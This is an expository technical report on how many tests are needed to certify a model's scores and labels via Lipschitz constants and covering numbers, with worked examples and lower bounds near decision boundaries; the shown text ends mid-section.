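# Sample-size bounds for certifying a model near its decision boundary

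## What it means to certify a model from a finite number of tests

Certifying a machine-learning model means establishing that its output stays within stated limits on a whole region of inputs. Such a region usually contains infinitely many inputs, so a certificate based on finitely many tests needs an assumption that extends the results to untested inputs. The usual assumption limits how fast the output can change as the input changes, and the number of tests needed then depends on that limit and on the size of the region. Researchers in optimisation, control engineering and neural-network verification have all used this argument, mostly in their own notation. The argument is harder to apply to classifiers, because their predicted class can change between two nearly identical inputs.

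### Scores, labels and the decision boundary

A classifier computes a real number, called a score, for each class and outputs the class with the highest score as its label. Suppose a model monitors a machine using temperature x₁ and vibration x₂, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Its score for "fault" is x₁ + x₂, and its score for "normal" is always 1. The input (0.9, 0.7) has a fault score of 1.6, so the model labels it "fault", while (0.3, 0.4) has a fault score of 0.7, so the model labels it "normal".

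The margin m(x) is the difference between the two scores, here x₁ + x₂ − 1. Its sign gives the label, and its size gives the distance in score from a tie. That distance is 0.6 for the first input and 0.3 for the second. The inputs with a margin of zero form the decision boundary, which in this model is the diagonal line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The same definition applies to an image classifier, although it takes thousands of input values and its boundary can't be drawn. With more than two classes, the margin is the difference between two of the scores, usually the top two.

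As the input moves, a classifier's scores change gradually but its label jumps. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a function with a bounded rate of change has to be continuous, so no classifier that ever changes its label can have such a bound. Its scores can, so a certificate of this type applies directly to the scores, and any conclusion about labels needs a further step.

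### Deviation from a reference

The goal is often to certify that a model stays close to a reference. If f is the tested model's score and g is the reference's, the output deviation at x is h(x) = |f(x) − g(x)|. The tolerance ε is the largest deviation the certificate is meant to allow.

A common case is compression, in which engineers shrink a network to fit a small device, either by storing its weights with fewer digits (quantization) or by deleting parts of it (pruning). They want to know that the small network still behaves like the large one. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) writes the strict form of this demand as h(x) ≤ ε for every x in the input domain. One attraction of this demand is that it is easy to state. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) observes that specifying what a network should do is at best a partly solved problem, whereas "the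 same as the old network, to within ε" takes one line. The paper distinguishes this condition on scores from Top-1 equivalence, a condition on labels that requires the two networks to always pick the same class.

The machine monitor shows that a small score deviation and an unchanged label are different conditions. Suppose compression turns its fault score into 0.9x₁ + 1.05x₂. At (1, 0.5) the score drops from 1.5 to 1.425, a deviation of 0.075, and the label stays "fault". At (0.52, 0.49) the score drops from 1.01 to 0.9825, a smaller deviation of 0.0275, but the label flips to "normal".

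The reference can also be a physical system. Control engineers train a network to predict how a robot or vehicle will move, then plan with the network instead of the physical system, so they need to know how wrong its predictions can be. The reference can also be a written specification. If the specification is a limit, such as the highest voltage a power grid tolerates, the deviation is how far the model's output exceeds it.

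When the model and its reference are both networks with known weights, a program can in principle decide whether they are equivalent without any tests. Teuber and colleagues proved that deciding Top-1 equivalence is coNP-complete for networks built from ReLU units (the standard piecewise-linear kind), and earlier work had shown the same for ε-equivalence. No known method for either problem is fast on every large network. When the reference is a physical system, it has no weights to analyse, so the model can only be checked against measurements.

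### What passing tests proves by itself

Suppose a model passes N tests with a deviation of exactly zero each time. A second model that equals the first everywhere except at one untested input, where its score is off by 1,000, would pass the same N tests. The results therefore cannot distinguish the two models, however large N is.

Aguilar Martín (2026), in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, proves that if two candidate learned simulators agree at every sampled input, no measure computed only from their outputs at those inputs can distinguish them. Any preference between them has to come from prior knowledge or from the specification. The paper's experiments show that the problem also occurs outside contrived functions. In one experiment, a simulated cart can run into a wall, and the candidate simulator is exact except that the wall is missing. In the setting where contact is rarest, about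 one random test run in 400 touches the wall. A planner that relied on the simulator without the wall drove the cart into the wall in every episode, and the cart stayed pinned there.

Choosing the tests more cleverly does not help. Finding the largest deviation in a region means finding the global maximum of h. *Global optimization requires global information* (Baritompa and Stephens, 1996) shows that a deterministic algorithm without global information about a function must sample a dense set, one with points arbitrarily close to every input, to find the function's optimum value. No finite set is dense in a continuous region. The paper also shows analogous limits for randomized algorithms.

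### The Lipschitz constant

The global information that most certificates use is a Lipschitz constant, after the nineteenth-century German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz. A function f has Lipschitz constant L on a region if, for all inputs x and y in it,

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · dist(x, y).

This means the output changes by at most L per unit of distance. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026), a review, explains that for a differentiable function on a convex region, the smallest valid L is the size of the steepest gradient. It also proves that the constant of a sum is at most the sum of the constants. So if the tested model has constant L₁ and the reference has constant L₂, the constant of the deviation h, which this report writes as Λ, is at most L₁ + L₂. Λ can be far smaller when the two functions rise and fall together.

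*Planning with Learned Dynamics* (Knuth, Chou and colleagues, 2020) gives a one-dimensional example that compares a true system with a learned straight-line model on the interval from −1 to 2. The largest error at the data points is 0.1161, and no input in the interval lies more than 0.3633 from a data point. The error has Lipschitz constant 0.1919, so moving from the nearest data point to any other input can add at most 0.1919 × 0.3633 ≈ 0.070 to the error. The error anywhere in the interval is therefore at most about 0.186. With a constant of 10, the same data would give a useless bound of about 3.75, so the result depends heavily on the Lipschitz constant assumed.

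The constant Λ rules out the isolated spike at z. If h equals 0.5 at some input and Λ is 2, then h stays above 0.1 at every input closer than 0.2, because it can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance. A large error therefore extends over a region of inputs, and tests spaced closely enough will land in that region. Aguilar Martín derives the general form of this argument for pairs of Lipschitz models, and also notes that it does not cover the missing wall, because the cart's velocity jumps to zero the instant it meets the wall and a function with a jump has no finite Lipschitz constant.

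### Distances, covers and packings

"Closely enough" needs a definition of distance. Two definitions are standard for inputs that are lists of numbers. The Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squares of the coordinate differences. The largest-coordinate distance is the largest absolute difference in any one coordinate. Between (0.2, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.7), the Euclidean distance is 0.5 and the largest-coordinate distance is 0.4. In d dimensions, the Euclidean distance can be up to √d times the largest-coordinate distance.

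A Lipschitz constant depends on the distance used to define it. The margin x₁ + x₂ − 1 has constant 2 under the largest-coordinate distance, since raising both inputs by 0.1 raises the margin by 0.2. Under the Euclidean distance, its constant is √2. A certificate that combines the constant for one distance with a test-point spacing measured in the other can be wrong.

A cover of radius ρ, also called a net, is a set of points such that every input in the region lies within ρ of at least one of them. The covering number is the fewest points that form a cover. On the interval from 0 to 1 with ρ = 0.25, the points 0.25 and 0.75 form a cover, and one point is not enough, so the covering number is 2. The packing number is the most points that fit in the region with every pair more than ρ apart. For the same interval and radius, the packing number is 4, and 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 are one such set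 of points.

The covering number at radius ρ is at most the packing number at separation ρ and at least the packing number at separation 2ρ. The lecture notes *High-dimensional probability and statistics* (Roch and Lin, 2021) give a short proof. If we keep adding points more than ρ from all earlier ones until no more fit, every input lies within ρ of some point, since otherwise it could be added. The packing is therefore also a cover, which gives the upper bound. Two points more than 2ρ apart cannot share a ball of radius ρ, so a cover of radius ρ needs at least as many points as the packing number at separation 2ρ. We use covers to establish what a set of tests can guarantee, and packings to show that fewer tests would leave a gap.

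### Every input, most inputs, the average input

The claim "The compressed model matches the original to within 0.1" is ambiguous. Read strictly, it is a worst-case certificate, meaning that h(x) ≤ 0.1 for every input in the region. A mass certificate is weaker. It guarantees, with confidence 1 − δ, that the inputs with h(x) > 0.1 have total probability at most p under a stated distribution. A claim about the mean deviation is weaker in a different way. An ordinary test-set error estimates this kind of quantity.

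If the deviation is 0 on 99.9% of inputs and 5 on the remaining 0.1%, the mean is 0.005, well below a tolerance of 0.1. The mass claim holds with p = 0.001, but the worst-case claim fails because the largest deviation is fifty times the tolerance. A worst-case certificate implies the other two for any distribution on the region, but neither of them implies a worst-case certificate. A mean of 0.005 guarantees only that the deviation exceeds 0.1 on no more than 5% of inputs.

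Averages can hide errors on individual inputs. Earlier research cited in *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) found that a compressed language model can keep its accuracy while many of its answers change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In *Data-Efficient System Identification via Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2024) trained ordinary networks and networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound to imitate a simulated linear system. The mean squared test errors were almost identical, at 0.00541 and 0.00540, but the bounds they could prove on the largest error were 2.36 for the ordinary networks and 0.51 for the others. The ordinary networks' largest error may be smaller than 2.36, but the mean test error can't show whether it is.

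Researchers disagree about whether the strict claim is needed. Li and colleagues think it is often too strict, because a single bad input, however rare, invalidates the certificate, and a network that deviates on 0.5% of inputs fails just as one that deviates on 10% does. They certify a share of inputs instead. But *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025), a study of networks that set the output of power stations, warns that statistical checks may miss the rare inputs where violations are most severe. A mass certificate also holds only for the distribution that generated the tests, and a planner or an attacker may choose inputs from outside it. In Aguilar Martín's cart experiment, the region where the random tests were provably informative received only 1.9% of the misled planner's queries.

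### Why the boundary attracts attention

A deviation in a classifier's score matters to the user mainly when it changes the label, and near the boundary a small deviation is enough to do that. When the machine monitor's margin is 0.6, a shift of 0.5 leaves the label unchanged, but when the margin is 0.01, a shift of only 0.02 can change it.

Measurements on compressed models are consistent with this. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) covers reward models, which score a language model's candidate answers so that a program can choose between them. Across 30 combinations of model and quantization method, between 88.9% and 100% of the changed choices had an original margin no more than twice the typical shift in margin that quantization causes. This is partly arithmetic, because a choice changes only if the shift exceeds its margin, and a shift rarely exceeds twice its typical size. Compression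 also doesn't seem to push scores towards the boundary in particular. In the language models of *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026), it pushed them towards a flip no more than random noise would.

The share of inputs near a tie varies widely with the data. For the small decision model in *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), 4% of items from its own family of tasks had a log-probability margin below one, compared with 59% of items from public test sets. The same compression flipped more decisions on the public sets, and the difference in margins explains much of the gap.

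### A running example

The calculations in later sections use the same set of numbers. The input space is the unit cube of dimension d, so each input is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1. The machine monitor has d = 2, and a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has d = 784. The distance between two inputs is the largest difference between their corresponding coordinates, unless the text states otherwise. The deviation has Lipschitz constant Λ = 2, the largest possible when the two models each have a constant of 1. The tolerance is ε = 0.1, and the largest deviation seen in the tests is η = 0.05.

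Every tested input therefore passes by a margin of at least 0.05. For a worst-case certificate, the tests must be close enough together that the deviation at any untested input is at most 0.05 higher than at the nearest tested input.

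## How many tests a continuous region needs

The number of tests a worst-case certificate needs depends on the Lipschitz constant and the region's size, but far more on the region's dimension.

### The covering bound

Suppose the tests form a cover of radius ρ, and none of them shows a deviation above η. Pick any input x in the region. Because the tests form a cover, some test point t lies within ρ of x. Between t and x the deviation can rise by at most Λ per unit of distance, so

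h(x) ≤ h(t) + Λ · dist(x, t) ≤ η + Λρ.

This works for every x, so the deviation is at most η + Λρ on the whole region. The certificate requires h(x) ≤ ε, which follows whenever

ρ ≤ (ε − η) / Λ.

The slack, s = ε − η, is the amount by which the worst test result stays under the tolerance. The one-dimensional calculation by Knuth and colleagues is an instance of this bound.

It remains to count the tests. Under the largest-coordinate distance, the inputs within ρ of a test point fill a cube of side 2ρ centred on that point. To cover a cubic region of side D, cut it into small cubes of side at most 2ρ and put one test at the centre of each. Each edge of the region then has D/(2ρ) pieces, rounded up to a whole number, and the number of tests is

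N = ⌈D/(2ρ)⌉^d,

where the half-brackets mean rounding up.

In the running example the slack is 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05 and Λ is 2, so ρ is 0.025. The small cubes have side 0.05, and 20 of them fit along each edge of the unit cube, so the certificate needs 20^d tests. The machine monitor, with its two inputs, needs 400 tests, a model with ten inputs needs about 10^13, and the 784-pixel image needs about 10^1020. At a billion tests per second, the ten-dimensional run takes a little under three hours, and a fifteen-dimensional run would take over a thousand years. *Certificate-Guided Pruning for Stochastic Lipschitz Optimization* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) similarly describes the basic form of its own certified search as intractable above 15 dimensions, because the covering number grows too fast.

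The slack also has a large effect, because it is part of the quantity raised to the d-th power. The table holds ε = 0.1 and Λ = 2 fixed and varies only the largest deviation observed in the tests.

| Largest deviation seen, η | Slack, s | Radius, ρ | Tests for d = 2 | Tests for d = 10 | Tests for d = 784 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 100 | 10^10 | 10^784 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 400 | about 10^13 | about 10^1020 |
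| 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 10,000 | 10^20 | 10^1568 |

A tester has to choose ρ before knowing η. If the tester builds the grid assuming η = 0.05 and one test gives 0.09, the inputs around that test lose their guarantee until the tester adds more points there.

Overestimating Λ increases the number of tests needed, just as losing slack does. Doubling Λ halves ρ and multiplies the count by 2^d, which is about a thousand for ten inputs. Underestimating Λ is more dangerous because it spaces the tests too far apart, which Shihab and colleagues warn makes the certificate invalid.

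Measurement error also reduces the slack. If each measured deviation can be wrong by up to a, the true deviation at a test point may be as high as η + a, and the bound becomes η + a + Λρ. In the running example, an error of 0.025 halves the remaining slack and raises the count from 20^d to 40^d. If the error is random, the tester can reduce it by averaging repeated measurements, but the number of repeats needed grows roughly as 1/s².

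### Other shapes and other distances

The exponent d also appears for regions other than cubes, such as a ball of radius R with Euclidean distance. Volume grows as the d-th power of the radius, so a ball of radius ρ has a fraction (ρ/R)^d of the region's volume, and covering the region takes at least (R/ρ)^d such balls.

An upper limit comes from placing points in the region more than ρ apart until no more fit. These points form a cover of radius ρ, by the argument in Roch and Lin's notes. The balls of radius ρ/2 around them do not overlap, and all lie inside a ball of radius R + ρ/2. Comparing volumes shows that there are at most ((R + ρ/2)/(ρ/2))^d = (1 + 2R/ρ)^d points. With R = 0.5 and ρ = 0.025, the covering number lies between 20^d and 41^d, which is between 400 and 1,681 for two inputs and between about 10^13 and 10^16 for ten.

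*A Lipschitz Matrix for Parameter Reduction in Computational Science* (Hokanson and Constantine, 2019) uses a version that applies to any convex region. The covering number is at least the ratio of the region's volume to the volume of a ball of radius ρ. If the region contains such a ball, the covering number is at most 3^d times that ratio.

The choice of distance greatly affects the number of tests needed in high dimensions. In 784 dimensions, a Euclidean ball of radius 0.025 has a far smaller volume than a cube of side 0.05. If the constant of 2 has been established only for Euclidean distance, not for the largest-coordinate distance, the count for the image rises from about 10^1020 to at least 10^1909. The count is larger because the Euclidean assumption is weaker. A function with Euclidean constant 2 can change by as much as 2√784 = 56 when every pixel moves by 1, whereas under the running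 example's assumption it can change by at most 2.

### Small regions are cheap

A cube of side 0.05 needs only one test, at its centre, in any dimension. For the greyscale image, one test that shows a deviation of 0.05 certifies every image in which each pixel is within 0.025 of its value in the tested image. Every pixel can therefore change at once by about six levels on the usual scale of 255 grey levels.

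The number of tests then rises abruptly. A cube of side 0.1 needs two small cubes along each edge, or 2^d in total, which is about 10^236 tests for the image. The neighbourhood of one input is therefore easy to certify up to a definite radius, but certification becomes infeasible soon beyond it. Shihab and colleagues rely on the ease of certifying small regions in a variant of their search for problems with more than 50 dimensions. The variant keeps separate certificates inside small "trust regions" around promising inputs, and each certificate covers only its own region.

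### Why fewer tests leave a gap

The covering bound shows that 20^d tests are enough. Perhaps a cleverer argument could draw the same conclusion from fewer. To see that it cannot, suppose that every test returns exactly η, but some input z lies further than (ε − η)/Λ from all of them. Let r be the distance from z to the nearest test, and consider the deviation

h*(x) = η + Λ · max(0, r − dist(x, z)).

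The function h* is flat at height η except for a cone-shaped bump centred on z. The sides of the cone have slope Λ, so h* stays within the Lipschitz limit. The bump ends at distance r from z, so every test still returns η. At z, the deviation is η + Λr, which exceeds ε.

A tester who sees η at every test therefore cannot tell a model that deviates by η everywhere from one that breaks the tolerance at z. Any rule that certifies the first model from these results also wrongly certifies the second. The tests exclude every such z only if they form a cover of radius (ε − η)/Λ, so the covering number is necessary as well as sufficient. In the running example, where both models must have constants of 1, a tested model with score h*/2 and a reference with score −h*/2 produce this bump.

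The machine monitor example shows how exact the count is. Twenty evenly spaced marks along each edge of the unit square, including both ends, define a grid of 400 points. Neighbouring points are 1/19 ≈ 0.053 apart, so no test can be within 0.025 of more than one. With 399 tests, at least one grid point is more than 0.025 from every test, and a bump there can raise the deviation from 0.05 to just over 0.1.

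Choosing each test after seeing the earlier results makes no difference here. If every answer is η, a deterministic strategy tests a list of points that could have been fixed in advance, and the bump can go in any gap the list leaves. *Intrinsic complexity of Black-Box Optimization* (Nesterov, 2012) bases its proof on the same idea, using what Nesterov calls a resisting oracle. The oracle answers zero to every query, and the bad function is constructed only after the search stops. The proof shows that finding the minimum of an L-Lipschitz function on the unit cube to within an accuracy ε takes at least (L/2ε)^d evaluations. With L = 2 and ε equal to the slack of 0.05, this is again 20^d. Nesterov concludes that a uniform grid is optimal in the worst case.

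*A Distributional View of High Dimensional Optimization* (Benning, 2025) extends the result to regions of other shapes. The smallest number of evaluations that guarantees a near-optimal input is either the covering number at radius ε/L or one less. One fewer may be enough because a searcher can name an input without testing it. Certification can't rely on an untested input, so it takes the full covering number.

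Choosing tests at random doesn't make a small number of them sufficient either. Suppose a bump is centered at a randomly chosen one of the 20^d grid points and is narrow enough that bumps at different points would not overlap. Each test can detect a bump at no more than one of these points, so N tests find it with probability at most N/20^d. For a model with ten inputs, a million tests find the bump with a probability of at most about one in ten million.

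### Narrower assumptions

The lower bound covers all functions with a given Lipschitz constant, so a tester who knows more about the deviation may need fewer tests. Measuring gradients along with values doesn't help by itself, because the bump function is flat around each test and its gradient there is zero, like the harmless model's. A limit on how fast the gradient changes does help, because a bump with rounded sides has to be wider to reach the same height. Benning shows that this limit reduces the exponent from d to d/2. A ReLU network doesn't satisfy it, since the network's gradient jumps where its linear pieces meet. Even if it did, the image would still need about 10^510 tests.

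A larger saving is possible when the function varies in only a few directions. Hokanson and Constantine replace the single constant L with a matrix that sets a different limit for each direction. In their example, covering a square takes nine points with the constant and three with the matrix. If the matrix has rank r, meaning the function changes along only r independent directions, the exponent falls from d to r. A ten-input model whose deviation depends on only two inputs would need 400 tests instead of 10^13, because the tester can fix the other eight at any value.

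But the tester has to assume that the other eight are irrelevant, just as they have to assume the Lipschitz constant. Hokanson and Constantine say that functions with this exact property are rare in their experience, and that approximate cases are more common. Compression usually alters weights throughout a network, so there is no obvious reason for the resulting deviation to depend on only a few of the inputs.

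### Using earlier answers to choose the next test

The bump argument relies on every test returning the same result. In practice deviations vary, so earlier results are informative. A test at t rules out a violation at every input within (ε − h(t))/Λ of t, so a lower result rules out violations in a larger ball. The tests certify the region exactly when these balls cover it.

In the running example, a test that shows a deviation of 0.05 clears a cube of side 0.05, and a test that shows zero deviation clears a cube of side 0.1. If the machine monitor's deviation is up to 0.05 on the left half of the square and zero on the right half, the left half needs 200 tests and the right half needs 50, for a total of 250 instead of 400. With ten inputs, the same arrangement saves less than half of the tests, because almost all of the remaining tests go to the half with the larger deviation.

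The oldest method that works this way is the Piyavskii–Shubert algorithm, which two researchers published independently in 1972. After each test it computes the highest value that the function could take at each input, given the results so far:

U(x) = the smallest value, over all tests t, of h(t) + L · dist(x, t).

The graph of U looks like a set of upward-opening cones, one standing on each test result, with only the lowest surface kept. The algorithm makes its next test at the highest point of U, where the function could be largest. It can stop once that highest point is close enough to the largest value found. *Regret analysis of the Piyavskii–Shubert algorithm for global Lipschitz optimization* (Bouttier, Cesari and Gerchinovitz, 2020) proves that the algorithm never tests two inputs within (accuracy)/L of each other. But finding the highest point of U is itself a hard geometric problem,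 and the time it takes is thought to grow exponentially with the dimension.

Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates*, work out how far such methods can reduce the number of tests. They call an algorithm certified if, after every test, it outputs an input and an upper limit on how far the function's value there falls short of its maximum. This limit must hold for every function with the given Lipschitz constant. They then count the tests the algorithm makes before the limit drops to the desired accuracy.

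This is the limit a tester needs. If the largest deviation found is η and the algorithm guarantees that the true maximum is at most s higher, then no deviation exceeds η + s = ε. The search must therefore be accurate to within the slack, s. Optimisation papers usually write ε for this accuracy.

Their algorithm, c.DOO, avoids the hard geometry by working with a fixed set of nested cells. On the unit cube it runs as follows:

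1. Treat the whole cube as one cell and test its centre.
2. Give each cell an upper bound, equal to the value at its centre plus L times its width.
3. Split the cell with the highest upper bound into 2^d equal cubes and test the centre of each.
4. Subtract the largest value found so far from the upper bound of the cell just split. The result is the current certificate. Stop if it is small enough, and otherwise return to step 2.

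Cells with low upper bounds never reach the front of the queue, so the tests are concentrated where the function is large. Choosing n tests takes O(n log n) time, which is negligible compared with the time needed to run the model.

### The cost for a particular function

Bachoc and colleagues prove that the number of tests c.DOO makes is at most a constant times

∫ dx / (max h − h(x) + s)^d,

where the integral runs over the whole region. The constant depends on L and on d, but not on the accuracy. Pierre Hansen and two co-authors had found the one-dimensional case in 1991 and written that an extension to more dimensions "appears to be difficult".

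The integral adds up the required density of tests. Near an input x, tests can be about (max h − h(x) + s)/L apart, so the number of tests per unit of volume is the inverse of the d-th power of that distance. If a test attains the true maximum of h, then max h + s equals ε, and the numerator becomes ε − h(x), the same local allowance that determined the size of each test's ball.

They also prove that no certified algorithm can do much better on any given function, even one designed with that function in mind. Every certified algorithm needs at least the same integral times a smaller constant, which contains the factor

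(1 − Lip(h)/L)^d / (1 + log(s₀/s)).

Here Lip(h) is the function's true Lipschitz constant, L is the value the algorithm assumes, and s₀ is the largest possible error on the region. The logarithm weakens the bound only slightly. The numerator comes from the proof, which adds a bump to the real function, as in the flat case. The real function already has slopes up to Lip(h), so the bump's slope is limited to L − Lip(h) to keep the total within L. If L is twice the true constant, the factor is 2^−d, about one in a thousand for ten inputs. The factor shrinks towards zero as L approaches the true constant, so the theorem gives only a weak bound for tight constants in high dimensions.

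When L is exactly the function's smallest Lipschitz constant, the lower bound can fail altogether in two or more dimensions. One example is the function that equals L times the distance from the centre of a ball of radius 1. A first test at the centre returns 0, so no value in the ball can exceed L. A second test anywhere on the surface returns L, which certifies the maximum after only two tests, even though the integral grows at least as fast as 1/s^(d−1). Bachoc and colleagues regard the case as a curiosity, because someone who doesn't know the function is unlikely to know its smallest constant exactly.

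De Montbrun and Gerchinovitz (2023), in *Certified Multi-Fidelity Zeroth-order Optimization*, extend the theory to tests of adjustable precision, where more accurate measurements take more resources. Their algorithm measures roughly where the function lies far below its maximum and precisely only near the top, and they prove that its total resource use is close to the lowest possible. This saves resources when the function has a narrow peak, but a nearly flat function needs precise measurements everywhere.

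### Peaked and flat deviations

If the deviation has a single sharp peak and falls away at a steady slope in every direction, the number of tests grows only as log(1/s), where s is the accuracy. Inputs whose deviation is between g and 2g below the peak lie at a distance proportional to g from it, and tests among them need a spacing proportional to g. Each such layer therefore needs about the same number of tests, and halving g repeatedly until it reaches s gives about log(1/s) layers. If the top of the peak is rounded, like a parabola, more inputs have a deviation close to the maximum, and Bouttier and colleagues find that the number of tests grows as (1/s)^(d/2).

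If the deviation is flat, every input is at the maximum, so there are no layers to skip. The integral equals the region's volume times 1/s^d, and the number of tests grows at the full grid-search rate of (L/s)^d, which appears in the optimisation literature as (L/ε)^d.

On the interval from 0 to 1, a deviation that peaks at 1 in the middle and falls to zero at both ends gives an integral of ln(1 + 1/s), where s is the accuracy. Tightening the accuracy from 0.05 to 0.0005 raises the integral from 3.0 to 7.6. For a flat deviation, the same change raises it from 20 to 2,000.

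The logarithm describes only how the number of tests grows with accuracy. The number also depends heavily on dimension. For the sharp peak, Bouttier and colleagues' bound multiplies the logarithm by 9^d, which is about 3.5 billion for ten inputs and 10^748 for the image. The true number may be lower, since this is an upper bound, but the result does not guarantee that a search in high dimensions will need few tests, even in the most favourable case.

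Among deviations with the same maximum, then, the flat one takes the most tests to certify. On a constant function, the first test already finds the maximum, as Bachoc and colleagues point out, and the remaining tests only show that no higher bump exists. The same holds for a model that agrees with its reference equally well everywhere, because no part of the region has a deviation far enough below the maximum for the tester to skip it.

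A model with smaller deviations is still easier to pass, because reducing the deviation at any input enlarges the ball that a test there can clear. In the running example, with the tolerance fixed, a deviation of zero everywhere takes 10^d tests, while a deviation of 0.05 everywhere takes 20^d. The logarithmic count applies when the deviation somewhere rises far above its value elsewhere and the tester wants to know how high it gets. If that peak exceeds the tolerance, the tester doesn't need its exact height, because one test with a deviation above ε is enough to fail the model.

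Even with adaptive testing, certifying a model that passes takes at least 10^d tests in the running example. A deviation cannot be negative, so a single test can clear a ball of radius at most ε/Λ, which is 0.05 here. Covering the unit cube with balls of that size takes 10^d tests, wherever the tester places them. For the 784-pixel image, adaptive testing can therefore reduce the count from about 10^1020 to 10^784 at best.

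## What changes near the decision boundary

The counts in the previous section are for the score deviation, which changes gradually everywhere, so they hold whether or not a decision boundary crosses the region. The boundary does matter for labels, because the neighbourhood whose label a test can settle is large far from the boundary and shrinks to almost nothing close to it.

### How far one test fixes the label

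Suppose the margin m has Lipschitz constant L and a test at x shows m(x) > 0. At any other input y, the margin is at least m(x) − L · dist(x, y), which stays positive as long as y is closer to x than m(x)/L. The same argument works for negative margins, so the test fixes the label at every input closer to x than

|m(x)| / L.

This distance is the label radius. With more than two classes, m is the gap between the top two scores, and L has to be valid for the difference between any two scores.

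The machine monitor's margin, x₁ + x₂ − 1, has Lipschitz constant 2 under the largest-coordinate distance, so the certified radius is half the margin. At (0.9, 0.7), the margin is 0.6 and the radius is 0.3. At (0.52, 0.49), the margin is 0.01 and the radius is 0.005. Both radii are exact because lowering both coordinates by the radius puts the point on the boundary.

Brau and colleagues give a version that starts from the Lipschitz constant of the whole list of scores. It divides by an extra factor, √2 for Euclidean distance and 2 for the largest-coordinate distance, because the top score may fall while the runner-up rises. For the machine monitor at (0.9, 0.7), this version gives a radius of 0.15 instead of 0.3, because it allows for changes in the "normal" score, which is constant. A tester who can bound the margin directly gets a larger radius.

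The label radius is generally only a lower limit on the distance to the boundary. If the margin rises more slowly than L allows, the boundary is further away than the radius. Brau and colleagues describe "signed distance classifiers", whose score equals the distance to the boundary, so the radius equals that distance too. Leino (2023), in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*, proves that for any boundary a Lipschitz function can produce, some score with the same boundary makes this kind of certificate exact. ReLU networks generally can't represent that score, because their inputs with a label radius of exactly r form a level surface of the margin made of flat pieces, whereas the inputs at Euclidean distance r from a corner of the boundary form a rounded surface.

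Leino estimates the loss with a thought experiment in which d flat pieces of boundary meet at right angles in a corner. No input in the cube of side r just opposite the corner gets a certificate for distance r, but only the inputs within r of the corner are that close to the boundary. The rest are further away and could have been certified. They make up 21% of the cube in two dimensions and 99.75% in ten. A larger network can reduce the loss by approximating the curve with more pieces. The problem doesn't arise in this example under the largest-coordinate distance, because every input in the cube is then within r of the corner.

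### Labels that no finite test set settles

The label radius is zero at the decision boundary. If the boundary crosses the region and the tester's L is even slightly larger than the margin's true constant, the ball of inputs whose labels a test determines stops short of the boundary. Any finite number of tests therefore leaves a gap of positive width all along the boundary, and more tests narrow the gap without closing it.

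At an input in the gap, a bump like the one in the previous section can change the sign of the margin without changing any test result or exceeding the limit L. Two models can therefore label that input differently and still produce identical test results, so no analysis of those results can certify its label.

Knowing the constant L exactly helps only in special cases. With one input and a margin of slope exactly L that crosses zero at 0.5, tests at 0 and 1 determine every label except the one at 0.5, where the margin is zero. For the machine monitor, the square around each test touches the diagonal boundary only at one corner, so any finite number of tests leaves some points near the boundary uncovered.

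Finite testing therefore can't establish that two models always pick the same class on a region that the boundary crosses, but it can show that their scores differ by at most ε everywhere, using the number of tests already derived. It can also determine the label of every input outside the boundary band, which is the set of inputs with |m(x)| ≤ τ, or produce a set S that contains the whole boundary and lies inside the band.

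The last two results are nearly equivalent. If the tests determine every label outside the band, the inputs whose labels remain undetermined form such a set S. Conversely, given such a set S, the margin is never zero outside it, so the label is constant on each connected piece of the remaining region, and one test per piece determines it.

### Where two models can disagree

A certificate for scores also limits where labels can differ. Let f_A and f_B be the tested model's scores for classes A and B, and let g_A and g_B be the reference's. Suppose every score deviates by at most ε, and at some input the reference picks A while the tested model picks B. Then f_A ≤ f_B, and so

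g_A ≤ f_A + ε ≤ f_B + ε ≤ g_B + 2ε.

The reference's margin between A and B is therefore at most 2ε. If there are other classes, the gap between its top two scores is no larger than that. By symmetry, the same limit applies to the tested model's margin, so the two models can disagree only where both models' margins are at most 2ε in size. The factor of 2 is necessary in general, because one score can fall by ε while the other rises by ε.

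With the running example's tolerance of 0.1, the disagreement band has a half-width of 0.2. The compressed machine monitor has a narrower band because compression changes only its "fault" score, from x₁ + x₂ to 0.9x₁ + 1.05x₂, and leaves the "normal" score at 1. The "fault" score changes by at most 0.1, at the input (1, 0), so the half-width is 0.1. This band covers 19% of the unit square. The models disagree on about 4% of the square, in two thin triangles between the old and new boundaries.

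The limit is also useful after testing because it applies to the tested model's own margin, which a program can read each time the model runs. If a small network has a certificate of ε = 0.1, the program can accept its label whenever the margin exceeds 0.2 and pass the remaining inputs to the large network. The accepted labels all match the large network's. This saves more computation when fewer inputs have margins of 0.2 or less.

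### Counting tests in shells

Certifying a model's scores requires closely spaced tests everywhere, but certifying its labels may require fewer, because a test far from the decision boundary has a large label radius.

The baseline is a uniform grid, which divides the unit cube into cells of side τ/L and tests the centre of each. Any input in a cell is at most τ/(2L) from the centre. If the input's margin exceeds τ in absolute value, the centre's margin exceeds τ/2 in absolute value, so the input lies within the centre's label radius. The grid has (L/τ)^d cells, which is again 20^d for L = 2 and τ = 0.1.

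The grid's cells are much smaller than necessary far from the boundary. We can instead divide the inputs outside the band into shells with margins from τ to 2τ, from 2τ to 4τ, and so on. In a shell that starts at margin a, cells of side a/L are small enough, by the same argument as for the grid, so the side can double from each shell to the next.

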